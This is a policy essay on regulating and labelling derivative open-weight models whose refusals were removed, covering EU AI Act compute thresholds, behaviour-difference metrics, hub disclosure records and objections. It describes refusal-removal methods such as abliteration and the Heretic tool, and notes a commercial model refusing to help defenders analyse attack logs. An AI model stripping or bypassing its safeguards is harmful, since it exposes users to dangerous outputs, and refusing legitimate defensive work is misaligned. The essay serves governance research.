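| Change to A | Tokens | Compute | How many times smaller than the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning on 1,600 examples | 480,000 | 2.3 × 10^16 | About 10 million |
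| Refusal removal by fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.8 × 10^17 | 500,000 |
| Further training on medical texts | 10 billion | 4.8 × 10^20 | 500 |
| Further general training | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | At the threshold |

The first row assumes 300 tokens per example and one pass through the data. Training on that many examples sharply weakened refusals in some of Cao and colleagues' adapters. The further medical training in the third row would take about 20,000 times as much compute but might leave refusals intact.

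Abliteration adds very little compute under the European Commission's rules, because it involves no training. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights and excludes purely diagnostic work. That leaves only the small amount of arithmetic needed to edit the weights. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, but abliteration is too far below the threshold for that margin to matter.

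The number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, so the test is whether the new training used more than a third as many tokens as the original. The Commission wanted a relative threshold to treat small and large models equally, since training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The threshold does this, but it also rises with the amount of original training data. If A's developer had trained A on 30 trillion tokens, the threshold would double, although B's publisher might still need only 10 million tokens to remove the refusals.

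Depending on how compute is counted, C's publisher might become a provider by merging B with D, while B's publisher, who removed the refusals, would not. The Commission's method for estimating the cumulative compute of a merged model includes the compute that trained the weights being combined. If that method also applied to modifications, C's publisher might have to count D's entire training and could pass the one-third mark with a merge that takes only a few minutes to compute. If they could count only the merge itself, the figure would be close to zero. The guidelines do not specify which calculation is correct.

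### Whether the wording on systemic risk could catch refusal removal

The one-third figure is only an indicator. The rule, in paragraph 62, lists systemic risk separately from capabilities, so a regulator could argue that removing refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute it took. The Commission says that every case needs its own assessment. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, summarises the test in these general terms and adds that fine-tuning may meet it.

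The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, advises the public that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. It presents this high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. A hobbyist who read that page would reasonably conclude that abliteration brought no duties.

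The Act's definition of systemic risk is a bigger obstacle. It covers risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable in that sense. A was also trained with about one-fourteenth of the 10^25 FLOPs above which the Act presumes such capabilities. It would therefore normally have no systemic risk for B's publisher to increase, and the argument almost certainly fails for a model of its size.

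The argument is more plausible for a model already in the systemic-risk class. The definition also refers to reasonably foreseeable harm to public health and safety, which becomes more likely when a highly capable model stops refusing harmful requests. If the argument succeeded, the modifier would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. A court might hesitate to impose such heavy duties on someone who ran a free program for a few minutes. It might equally decide that anyone who removes safeguards from one of the world's most capable models should expect them.

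The original developer may have some responsibility in any case. The Commission transfers duties to the modifier partly because the original developer cannot foresee the effects of a very large modification. Refusal removal is easy to foresee, so the developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk should presumably consider it in its risk assessment, much as Tse and colleagues recommend. Doing so could make the original release safer, but it would not add a warning to the derivative's page.

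### Why the class would probably stay the same

The provider of a very capable model can ask the European Commission to exclude it from the systemic-risk class by showing that it presents no systemic risk. In paragraph 40, the Commission says it will not accept safeguards as grounds for exclusion. A model with high-impact capabilities therefore stays in the class however reliably it refuses harmful requests, and those refusals count only towards the provider's separate duty to reduce risk.

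If adding safeguards doesn't take a model out of the systemic-risk class, removing them presumably doesn't change its class either. This is an inference, because paragraph 40 concerns providers who contest a classification and the Commission doesn't apply it to derivatives, but the logic seems to carry over. A copy of a systemic-risk model with its refusals removed has the same capabilities as the original, so it would be in the same class.

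Ignoring refusals when classifying models prevents a developer from avoiding the strictest duties by adding safeguards that anyone with the weights can remove. But a reader who knows only the class can't tell S from T. The duties may not apply to T either, since S's developer is responsible for S, and T's publisher may have used too little compute to become a provider.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models. In principle, it could do this for a widely used derivative that caused serious harm, but the decision would apply only to that model and would probably come after people had noticed the problem.

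### Hobby publishers and open-source models

Even a publisher who passed the compute threshold might have few obligations. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supplier charges for them. Uploading a model to a public hub can count, in which case the uploader, rather than the hub, is the provider. The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, in principle excludes occasional supplies by hobbyists. A firm that publishes edited models to advertise its services would probably be covered, while a student who uploads one for fun probably would not. An account that takes requests from the public and publishes hundreds of models is harder to classify.

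Free and open-source models without systemic risk are also exempt from several duties under paragraph 73.

| Duty of a provider | Does it apply to an exempt open-source model? |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No |
| An EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | No |
| Copyright policy | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes |

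A loss of refusals would most naturally appear in the first two kinds of document. A modifier's copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the data used in the modification. An honest summary would give the reader a strong clue if B's publisher had fine-tuned A on harmful requests, but not if they had used abliteration, because there would be no training data to summarise.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish information about how to use the model, which in the European Commission's view includes its capabilities and limitations. Someone could argue that a model card fails this condition if it omits a known loss of refusals. But the Commission does not say whether "limitations" includes missing safeguards, and the condition matters only to someone who is already a provider. B's publisher is 500,000 times below the threshold, so it would not need the exemption.

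### Measuring the change in behaviour

Regulators could instead measure how much a change alters a model's behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025) describes several ways to do this. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They leave policymakers to decide how much change makes a model new.

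Their preferred method compares the two models' capability profiles. A tester scores each model in four broad areas of ability, takes the difference in each area, and adds up the differences. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| B, with refusals removed | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
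| A fine-tuned to draft contracts | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

If the threshold were 1.0, the contract-drafting model would count as new and B would not. The study acknowledges that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. It suggests adding a profile of propensities but leaves this for future work.

The other direct method compares the models' answers to individual questions. It uses a score called CAPA, which adjusts for the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy:

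```
CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Testers normally use CAPA with multiple-choice questions, but they could treat each unsafe request as a question with two possible outcomes, refusing and answering. Suppose A refuses 95 of 100 unsafe requests, and B refuses 10 of those 95 and answers the other 90 requests. They agree on 10 refusals and 5 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.15. The expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.14, which gives a CAPA of about 0.01. If the contract-drafting model refuses 94 of the 95 requests that A refuses and answers the other six, its CAPA with A is about 0.90.

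This method would easily pick out B if the tester included unsafe requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because breadth of ability defines a general-purpose model and because CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. That makes sense for deciding whether a model is broadly new, but being able to choose the questions is an advantage when detecting a loss of refusals. CAPA doesn't show the direction of a change, so a model that had become much more cautious than its parent could also get a low score. The tester would therefore also need to report the compliance rates of both models.

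Testing every derivative would be expensive, so the study also considers measures that might predict a change in behaviour, such as the cost of a modification, the compute, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration. It proposes systematically modifying a set of models, measuring how their capabilities change, and setting a threshold only if one of these measures predicts those changes well. Policymakers would also have to consider the direction of a change, because removing knowledge or skills from a model is much easier than adding them.

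Quantities such as the number of examples or bits look unpromising as predictors of changes in refusals. Cao and colleagues' adapters all used the same number of examples, yet some lost many refusals and others lost none. Kaya found that the number of bits does not predict the effect of quantising. A regulator would probably learn more from a publisher's statement that they used abliteration than from any of these quantities.

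Requiring everyone who publishes a fine-tuned model to test for small accidental losses of refusal behaviour would be a real burden. Testing for deliberate refusal removal would be less of one, because the removal takes few prompts to detect.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act already has a consequence-based test for changes to complete AI systems. It classes some systems as high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment. Before releasing one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" is a later change that the provider did not plan for in that assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

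A homework helper that only explains sums may not be high-risk, but one that assesses pupils' learning probably is. Suppose G marks pupils' work, and the company releases it with A, then switches to F to save money. If the loss of refusals meant that G no longer met the risk-management requirements, the switch would be a substantial modification, and the company would need a new assessment however little compute B's publisher had used.

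Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that the test does not transfer easily to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. They also consider whether a developer could assess a range of future fine-tuning in advance. That would require a reliable limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. They know of no technique that provides one and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. Cao and colleagues found that even the random seed affected how far refusals weakened, which supports this doubt.

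The rules for high-risk systems could still help the company get information. The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to agree in writing on the information the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If F came from an anonymous account on a registry, the company might struggle to get this agreement and have to choose another model. The company has some time, because these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk for their use, and from August 2028 to those in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments.

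### A ban that considers safeguards

In one narrow area, a system's legality under EU law now depends directly on whether it has adequate safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has banned certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. The Act prohibits releasing a system if its purpose is to produce such material, or if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it. The European Parliament and Council list refusal training among the possible safeguards, along with filters and restrictions on use.

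Two image generators with identical capabilities could therefore differ in legal status because only one has adequate safeguards. The ban has no compute threshold. It covers AI systems, so it would apply more clearly to an app built on an edited model than to the weights alone. It does not extend to phishing scripts or bomb-making instructions.

The ban also applies only if a system can produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification", which leaves unclear whether it covers open-weight models whose refusals can be removed. Retraining a model might well be significant. But programs such as Heretic automate refusal removal, so a regulator might look at how little effort it takes, while a developer would point to how much the model changes. The lawmakers say corrective measures should take account of how a system is distributed, including open-source release, but they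 don't settle this question.

### What legal critics propose

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue that compute alone is not enough. They wrote partly in response to an earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines, but one of their examples still fits the final rule. In their example, an organisation takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. If the organisation does not count as a provider, nobody has to evaluate the new model or reduce its risks, because the original developer did not do the fine-tuning and a chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

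They propose a hybrid test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a review of whether the modification introduces or increases risks. B's publisher would pass the compute part and fail the review. They also want developers and modifiers to test the original and modified models jointly, and suggest a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. Small companies would have simpler paperwork but remain liable for harm.

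The hybrid test would work best for deliberate changes. B's publisher knows that they removed the refusals, so they can see that the risk has risen without an elaborate review. Someone who fine-tunes A to draft contracts would have to review the result to find out whether they had any duties. Most would find little change in risk, and many hobbyists would probably skip the review. The test would need some way to spare people this review when their changes are unlikely to matter, which the Commission's compute threshold was meant to do.

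Hacker and Holweg also argue on economic grounds that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply. They apply this principle to developers of original models, because it is more efficient for one company to act at the source than for a thousand to act downstream. For refusal removal, the same principle would place the duty on B's publisher. A's developer can't stop people editing the weights, and the builder of G would have to investigate the model's whole ancestry, but B's publisher already knows about the removal and could disclose it in one sentence.

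Under the Act, a company that puts its own brand on a high-risk system is treated as its provider. Hacker and Holweg propose extending this rule to general-purpose models. F's uploader might then become a provider by presenting the model as their own, even without changing any weights. But the rule would be easy to avoid, because Hacker and Holweg would exempt an invented name such as "UnicornGPT".

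### California and China

Compute also determines which models California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers. The law, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers of such models must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of one. A was trained with about 1/140 of the threshold compute, and B's fine-tuning would add almost nothing to that.

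In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which required providers to test refusals directly. Providers had to sample at least 300 questions that a model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. If a company had offered F to the public in China, this test should have exposed the lost refusals, regardless of how much compute B's publisher had used.

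The Chinese test has limits as a model for other countries. Its questions reflect Chinese content rules, so R1-1776, which Perplexity changed to remove political censorship, might fail even if it still refused to help with weapons. The requirements also apply to services offered to the public, so someone who only uploads weights might never run the test.

### How a company's own rating can miss the change

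A company may also rate a model's risk itself before letting staff use it. If the rating relies on easily available information, the company building G could approve F after several checks unrelated to refusals.

| Basis for the rating | What the company would find for F | Why it could miss the change |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the original model | A, from a reputable developer | A's safety results stopped applying at B |
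| Benchmark scores | Close to A's | General ability can stay high when refusals fall |
| Malware scan | No malicious code | The change is in the weights |
| Refusal test | A high compliance rate | It could miss changes outside the test |

Each of the first three checks is useful. A well-known parent may come with useful documentation, and a benchmark can show whether F is good enough at mathematics to help pupils. A malware scan can help because some older model formats can run hidden code when a user opens the file. But it would be a mistake to combine three good results into an overall rating of "low risk". Risk fields in an AIBOM could have the same problem if the rating came from these checks.

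Hacker and Holweg recommend a method from engineering, failure mode and effects analysis, which would make the missing information easier to notice. Reviewers list the ways a product could fail, then rate each failure for severity, likelihood, and how hard it would be to detect. In a common version, they score each of these from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores.

G could fail by giving a pupil dangerous instructions. The company might rate the severity of this failure at 9 and the difficulty of detecting it at 8, because a pupil may not report it. The likelihood might be 2 with A and 7 with F, so multiplying the three scores would give 144 for A and 504 for F. These scores are invented, and real reviewers would disagree about them. But the company could not justify a likelihood of 2 with a mathematics benchmark or a clean malware scan. It would need evidence of how often F refuses, and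 until it had some, it could honestly record the likelihood only as "unknown".

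## What a record should contain, who should write it, and the case against

The company building G could replace that "unknown" with evidence if F came with a short record of changes to the model and testers' findings. Existing formats can hold most of this information, but mostly as free text that each publisher words differently. The minimal record below combines fields from those formats with researchers' suggestions, and omits anything that would not change a reader's decision.

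### A minimal record

| Field | Content | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Parent revision | The exact version of each parent | Which earlier warnings and test results to look up |
| Kind of change | Fine-tuned, edited without training, merged, quantised or copied | How much to retest |
| Stated purpose | The publisher's reason for the change | Whether to consider the model at all |
| Behaviour affected | The subjects on which the model now answers more or fewer requests | Which filters to add |
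| Compliance rate before and after | The parent's and the new model's results on the same named test | Whether to use the model |
| Tester | Who ran the test | Whether to repeat it |
| Signature | The publisher's signature on the record and the file's hash | Whether the record belongs to the downloaded file |

An author could enter "unknown" in any field, which would tell the company what it still had to find out.

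The closest existing proposal is the "safety card" in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It has fields for the parent's version, the method of any merge, the safety training used, and observed behaviour such as the share of direct harmful requests refused. A few of its questions have an "unknown" box. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card. But the template has nine sections, which also cover copyright, bias, and legal and financial advice, so it would take far longer to fill in. Chae and colleagues warn against overloading model cards. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) suggests a simpler "Customizations" field for fine-tuning or changes to a model's architecture. CycloneDX's pedigree can already hold an ancestor's exact version.

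The parent field is useful even to a reader who doesn't care about refusals. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites evidence that attack prompts optimised on a parent model work better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts optimised on unrelated models. If someone published such an attack on A, G's builder could decide the same day to test F against it.

Purpose and behaviour need separate fields because a publisher may weaken refusals without meaning to. Naming the affected subjects also distinguishes a model like R1-1776, which answers more questions about Chinese politics, from one like B.

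Software could draft the behaviour field. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna compare a parent model's answers with a fine-tuned model's and describe the change in 200 to 300 words. They told it to distinguish new refusal wording from a change in whether the answer contained usable content, and to report mixed results as mixed. A publisher would still have to check the draft against some of the answers.

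A compliance rate means little unless readers can find out how the tester measured it. In a pilot benchmark that Tech Against Terrorism described in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, changing only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The models fully refused 57% of all requests. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content anyway, so a tester who counted those answers as refusals would report 72%. The record should therefore link to the prompts and the grading rules. Chae and colleagues also ask for the number of prompts, the judge and the date.

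G's builder mainly needs the rate after the change. The rate before the change helps the builder identify the step where refusals were lost, and so whether an earlier model in the chain would be a better choice. *Silent Updates* (2026), a checklist for providers of closed models, is a precedent. It covers whether they name the exact version they tested, repeat safety tests after an update, and describe differences in refusal rates between versions.

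Here is the record for B and for E, the quantised copy of C, with invented figures:

| Field | Model B | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Parent revision | A, revision 9ae27d0 | C, revision 71be04d |
| Kind of change | Edited without training | Quantised to 4 bits |
| Stated purpose | To remove refusals | To run on cheaper hardware |
| Behaviour affected | Answers more harmful requests on every subject tested | Unknown |
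| Compliance rate before | 5% | Unknown |
| Compliance rate after | 90% | Unknown |
| Test | 100 plain requests in English, from a public set | None |
| Tester | B's publisher | Nobody |
| Signature | B's publisher | E's publisher |

E's publisher could complete this record in about a minute without testing anything. It would still be useful, because a program could follow the parent links from E through C to B and find the refusal removal there, and E's "unknown" entries would show that nobody had checked whether the loss persisted. Copying B's 90% into E's record would be a mistake, since merging B with D may have restored some refusals.

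### Who could write it

| Writer | Incentive | Cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader | Attention, if fewer refusals are the selling point; otherwise little | A minute to declare, much longer to test | Leaves fields empty, or does not know that refusals weakened |
| Editing software | Convenience for its users | Some programming, once | Users delete the record or switch to another tool |
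| Hub at upload | Reputation and political pressure | Computing time for every model | Covers one site, and misses small losses |
| Redistributor | More useful copies | Almost nothing, if a script does it | Presents the parent's results as the copy's own |
| Outside tester | Research, reputation or a paying customer | The highest per model | Tests only a few prominent models |

Only the uploader knows the purpose of a change, and those who remove refusals deliberately are often willing to state it. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai commissioned an edited version of a Mistral model and reported that it refused only 2.2% of requests. People who make other changes have less reason to state their purpose. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 28% of producers said that the lack of a clear standard for what to include often or always kept them from documenting a model fully. A short, fixed list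 of what to include would help with that, but not with time pressure, which more producers mentioned.

The program that changes the weights is better placed to record the parent and the method. It has just loaded the parent, so it can note the revision without asking the user. Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* argues that lineage and training-time modifications are among the properties that people can often capture reliably only while building a model. A program that records its own edit also avoids a problem raised by one consumer in Ajibode and colleagues' survey, who complained that most AIBOM generation tools produce "hallucinated or incomplete data" because they cannot inspect the model's internals.

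A few programs could record a large share of deliberate changes. Heretic, released only months earlier, produced 54% of the new edited models that 10a Labs identified in the first quarter of 2026. If it wrote a standard record by default, more than half of such models would start with one. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, calls refusal training "censorship", according to Stokel-Walker, so he might well reject a field named "safety". He might object less to a field for the number of refusals.

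Hugging Face already publishes one kind of test result for models that other people upload. According to *Hugging Face*, a page by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, a partner company scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading. A refusal test would be slower because the site would have to run each model. Ajibode and colleagues counted 505,277 active language models on the site in December 2025. If a short test took five minutes on one rented processor at $2 an hour, testing them all once would take about 42,000 processor hours and cost around $84,000. The real cost would be higher because the largest models need many processors and people upload new models every day, but the company might still be able to afford it.

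Politicians are pressing Hugging Face to do more. In July 2026, Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company what review it carried out before hosted image-editing tools became public, in a letter from Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The letter concerned sexual deepfakes, not refusals in language models. According to the letter, Hugging Face had reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was technically impossible. Testing a model once, at upload, is a much smaller task than monitoring all its use.

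Redistributors could preserve records with little effort, since one account, using a partly automated process, made 36% of the copies that 10a Labs counted. That account's software should link each copy to the parent model's signed record and list the copy's own test results as "unknown".

Outside testers are the most credible source of a compliance rate, but there are too few of them. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark began as a self-funded experiment and included only two edited models. Testers would do the most good by focusing on widely used models and checking a random sample of the rest.

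It would be sensible for the software to fill in the parent and the method, and for the uploader to state the purpose. The hub could then run a short test for large drops in refusals, sign the result, and show "unknown" for any field left blank.

### Voluntary tags, a required field or a legal duty

Voluntary tags already identify thousands of models whose publishers deliberately removed refusals. They work less well for other publishers' models. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, but only 75.2% included safety-specific fields. That figure probably overstates how many discuss refusals, because the study's list of safety-related keywords includes words as general as "capabilities" and "environment".

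User demand does not seem to fix the problem. In the same study, a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much information its card contained about safety and related subjects, and who developed the model mattered much more. AIBOMs have the same weakness, since Erfan and colleagues found that information such as safety risk assessments was often missing or sparse.

A hub could instead refuse to publish a derivative until the uploader had filled in the record, while accepting "unknown" as an answer. There is a precedent for setting conditions on uploads. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's content policy already requires users to reduce certain risks before uploading anything that people could misuse to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Ajibode and colleagues found that opposition depends on the mechanism. Many respondents expected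 resistance to a compulsory SPDX profile, and no consumer named it as a beneficial change, but no producer thought badges on the platform would be difficult to adopt.

A hub's rules apply only on that hub. *Monet* (2026) studied image-generating models tailored for harmful services and found that about 12% of those on the archive site CivArchive remained available there after their original platforms had banned them. Publishers might also move to a site that doesn't require the field. But a ban gives them a much stronger reason to leave than a form that accepts "unknown" as an answer.

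A legal duty could cover every site, at least within one country. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than the EU's threshold, so the duty would need a different trigger. It would also apply to hobbyists, and it is unclear who could enforce it against an anonymous account abroad. Chae and colleagues prefer self-regulation, partly because publishers can adapt it to the level of risk, but they warn that inadequate voluntary practice may lead to stricter laws.

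Contracts could do some of what a new law would do. The law firm Akerman advises companies to ask whether their supplier agreements address the risk of abliterated models in their supply chain. A company could make the minimal record a condition of purchase, and a supplier that knowingly entered a false statement would be in breach of contract.

On present evidence, a required hub field seems the best of these options. The case for a law is strongest for commercial suppliers who know that a model has lost its refusals and sell it to customers who do not know this. A law requiring every publisher to test for such losses would be premature.

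### Public positions

Few of the people and organisations involved have said anything specific about labelling lost refusals. Hugging Face supports "responsible openness" on its policy page and says it invests in transparency mechanisms and platform safeguards. A required field would be compatible with that position, but the company does not appear to have publicly supported or opposed one. The G7's cybersecurity agencies want AI developers to voluntarily record lineage and known limitations, but do not mention refusals.

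Safety researchers come closer. Casper and colleagues, who include staff of Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute, argue that managing the risks of open-weight models will require openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that there is no mechanism for evaluating derivatives before people use them, and that accountability weakens each time someone modifies and re-uploads a model.

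Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism and wrote the Combating Terrorism Center's article, wants obligations to extend along the supply chain to hosting platforms, model repositories and companies that run models for others. He also calls open models one of the most valuable developments in the field. He specifically proposes that developers try removing their own models' refusals before release and that companies running edited models on a large scale check their customers, but he does not ask for a label.

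Defenders of unrestricted models have mostly argued about access. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep Heretic available in case platforms removed abliterated models. He said that restricting such models to the powerful would entrench their power. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praises an open model "not hobbled by excessive guardrails" that helped Hugging Face respond to a cyberattack. Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

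Nobody in this debate seems to have argued in detail against requiring a record of lost refusals, so several of the objections below are inferred from these broader positions.

### Objections that rule out some mandatory labels

Weidmann objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI models may say. A mandatory label of "safe" or "unsafe" would extend that power, because it would treat any departure from the original developer's content policy as a defect. For example, R1-1776 could receive the same label as B because it answers questions about Taiwan.

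The best reply is that the minimal record contains no verdict. It shows which requests the tester used and how many the model answered, so readers can decide for themselves. The problem partly remains, because a hub that required one particular test would be choosing which refusals matter, and the "before" figure makes the parent's behaviour the standard of comparison. The hub could accept any published test, but then fewer results would be comparable. The objection rules out requiring a safety verdict, but it doesn't rule out requiring a factual record.

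Recording rules would also burden hobbyists and researchers. According to 10a Labs, 61% of the people who publish edited models have published only one, so they would have to learn the rules for a single upload. Chae and colleagues cite legal research by Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people, impose unnecessary costs and crowd out more useful information.

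Chae and colleagues answer that model cards have more sophisticated readers than privacy notices do. This is reasonable for G's builder but less convincing for the public. 10a Labs found 110 GitHub projects that mention Telegram, a messaging service where people without technical knowledge can talk to an edited model without ever seeing its card. The record can help those people only if the application's builder reads it.

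The objection about burden is strong enough to rule out compulsory testing, because someone who fine-tuned a model on their own laptop would need hundreds of prompts and a reliable grader to detect a small drop in refusals. It is much weaker against compulsory declaration, because choosing "unknown" takes a few seconds.

### Objections that affect the design

People who intend harm will not declare it, so a record cannot keep unrestricted models away from criminals. Its main purpose is to inform people like G's builder, who could use F without suspecting anything. It can often do that, because most of the publishers between A and F have no reason to lie.

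Partial disclosure can also be enough to identify an uncensored model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives the example of ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, whose publisher did not state in the metadata whether the model is uncensored, but did disclose fine-tuning it from an uncensored model on a toxic dataset. A publisher who also concealed the parent model would escape this check, so the hub has a reason to run its own short test.

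A hub that removed models because of their declarations would quickly discourage honest declarations. Hugging Face may have discouraged them by taking down the GLM-5.3 derivative named for "offensive cyber". A hub should decide what to host on other grounds, such as what a model was built to do, and punish false entries in the record more severely than honest ones.

Readers may also take a missing label as a sign of safety. If tags appear only on models that somebody has marked as "abliterated", an unmarked model looks normal. Some users are more careful, such as one consumer in Ajibode and colleagues' survey who avoids using a model in anything like a finished product if important information remains uncertain. But 11.6% of consumers did not verify a model's lineage at all.

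This objection favours a required field over voluntary tags, because the field would show "unknown" on pages that now show nothing. The word would have to be visible without being alarming, since it would appear on many harmless models. Nobody has measured how readers would interpret it, so a hub should try several wordings before choosing one.

Labels could also stigmatise lawful uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, said police might use such a model to simulate attacks. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to these models for testing defences.

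According to ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, Hugging Face's own security team had this problem when it tried to analyse the logs of the July 2026 cyberattack with a commercial model. The model refused because it could not tell a defender from an attacker, and the team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. ThreatDown does not say that anyone had removed that model's refusals, so the case is better evidence that defenders need fewer refusals than that they need edited models.

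Disclosing a model's origin can stigmatize it, even when the information is true and harmless. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that financial firms have hesitated to use models based on Chinese releases, partly because they fear that inherited censorship would distort the answers. Critics also attacked the software company Cursor for building a coding model on a Chinese release. A fuller record could help, because a publisher who had removed the censorship could show doubtful customers the test results.

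Neutral wording would reduce the stigma without hiding anything. "Answers 90% of the requests in this test" could describe either a research tool or a dangerous chatbot, and the publisher can use the purpose field to explain. Some companies would still reject every model with a high rate, which is the right decision if they are building a homework helper.

### An objection that depends on unmeasured facts

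Some evidence suggests that labels help people find unrestricted models. One of the largest redistributors in 10a Labs' study chose models to copy by looking for words such as "uncensored" in their names and metadata. ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models that their own publishers labelled as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days.

Those figures also suggest a reply. Publishers already advertise such models because they want people to find them, so a required record would add little for anyone who can search for "abliterated". It would add most for models like E and F, which have lost refusals without disclosure, but a person looking for an unrestricted model already has thousands of more obvious choices.

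A numerical compliance rate might do more harm than a tag, because visitors could use it to rank models by compliance. Hugging Face could show the rate on each model's page and provide it to inventory software, but leave it out of the site's search filters. Anyone could still write a program to collect the rates and publish a ranking, so this would only slow people down.

The balance depends on how many people with harmful intentions would find a better model because of the record, and how many builders would avoid an unsuitable one. The download counts cannot settle this because they do not show who downloaded a model or why. Hugging Face could get some evidence by adding the record to a random half of eligible pages and comparing later downloads. It could also ask a sample of application builders which model they chose and whether the record changed their choice.
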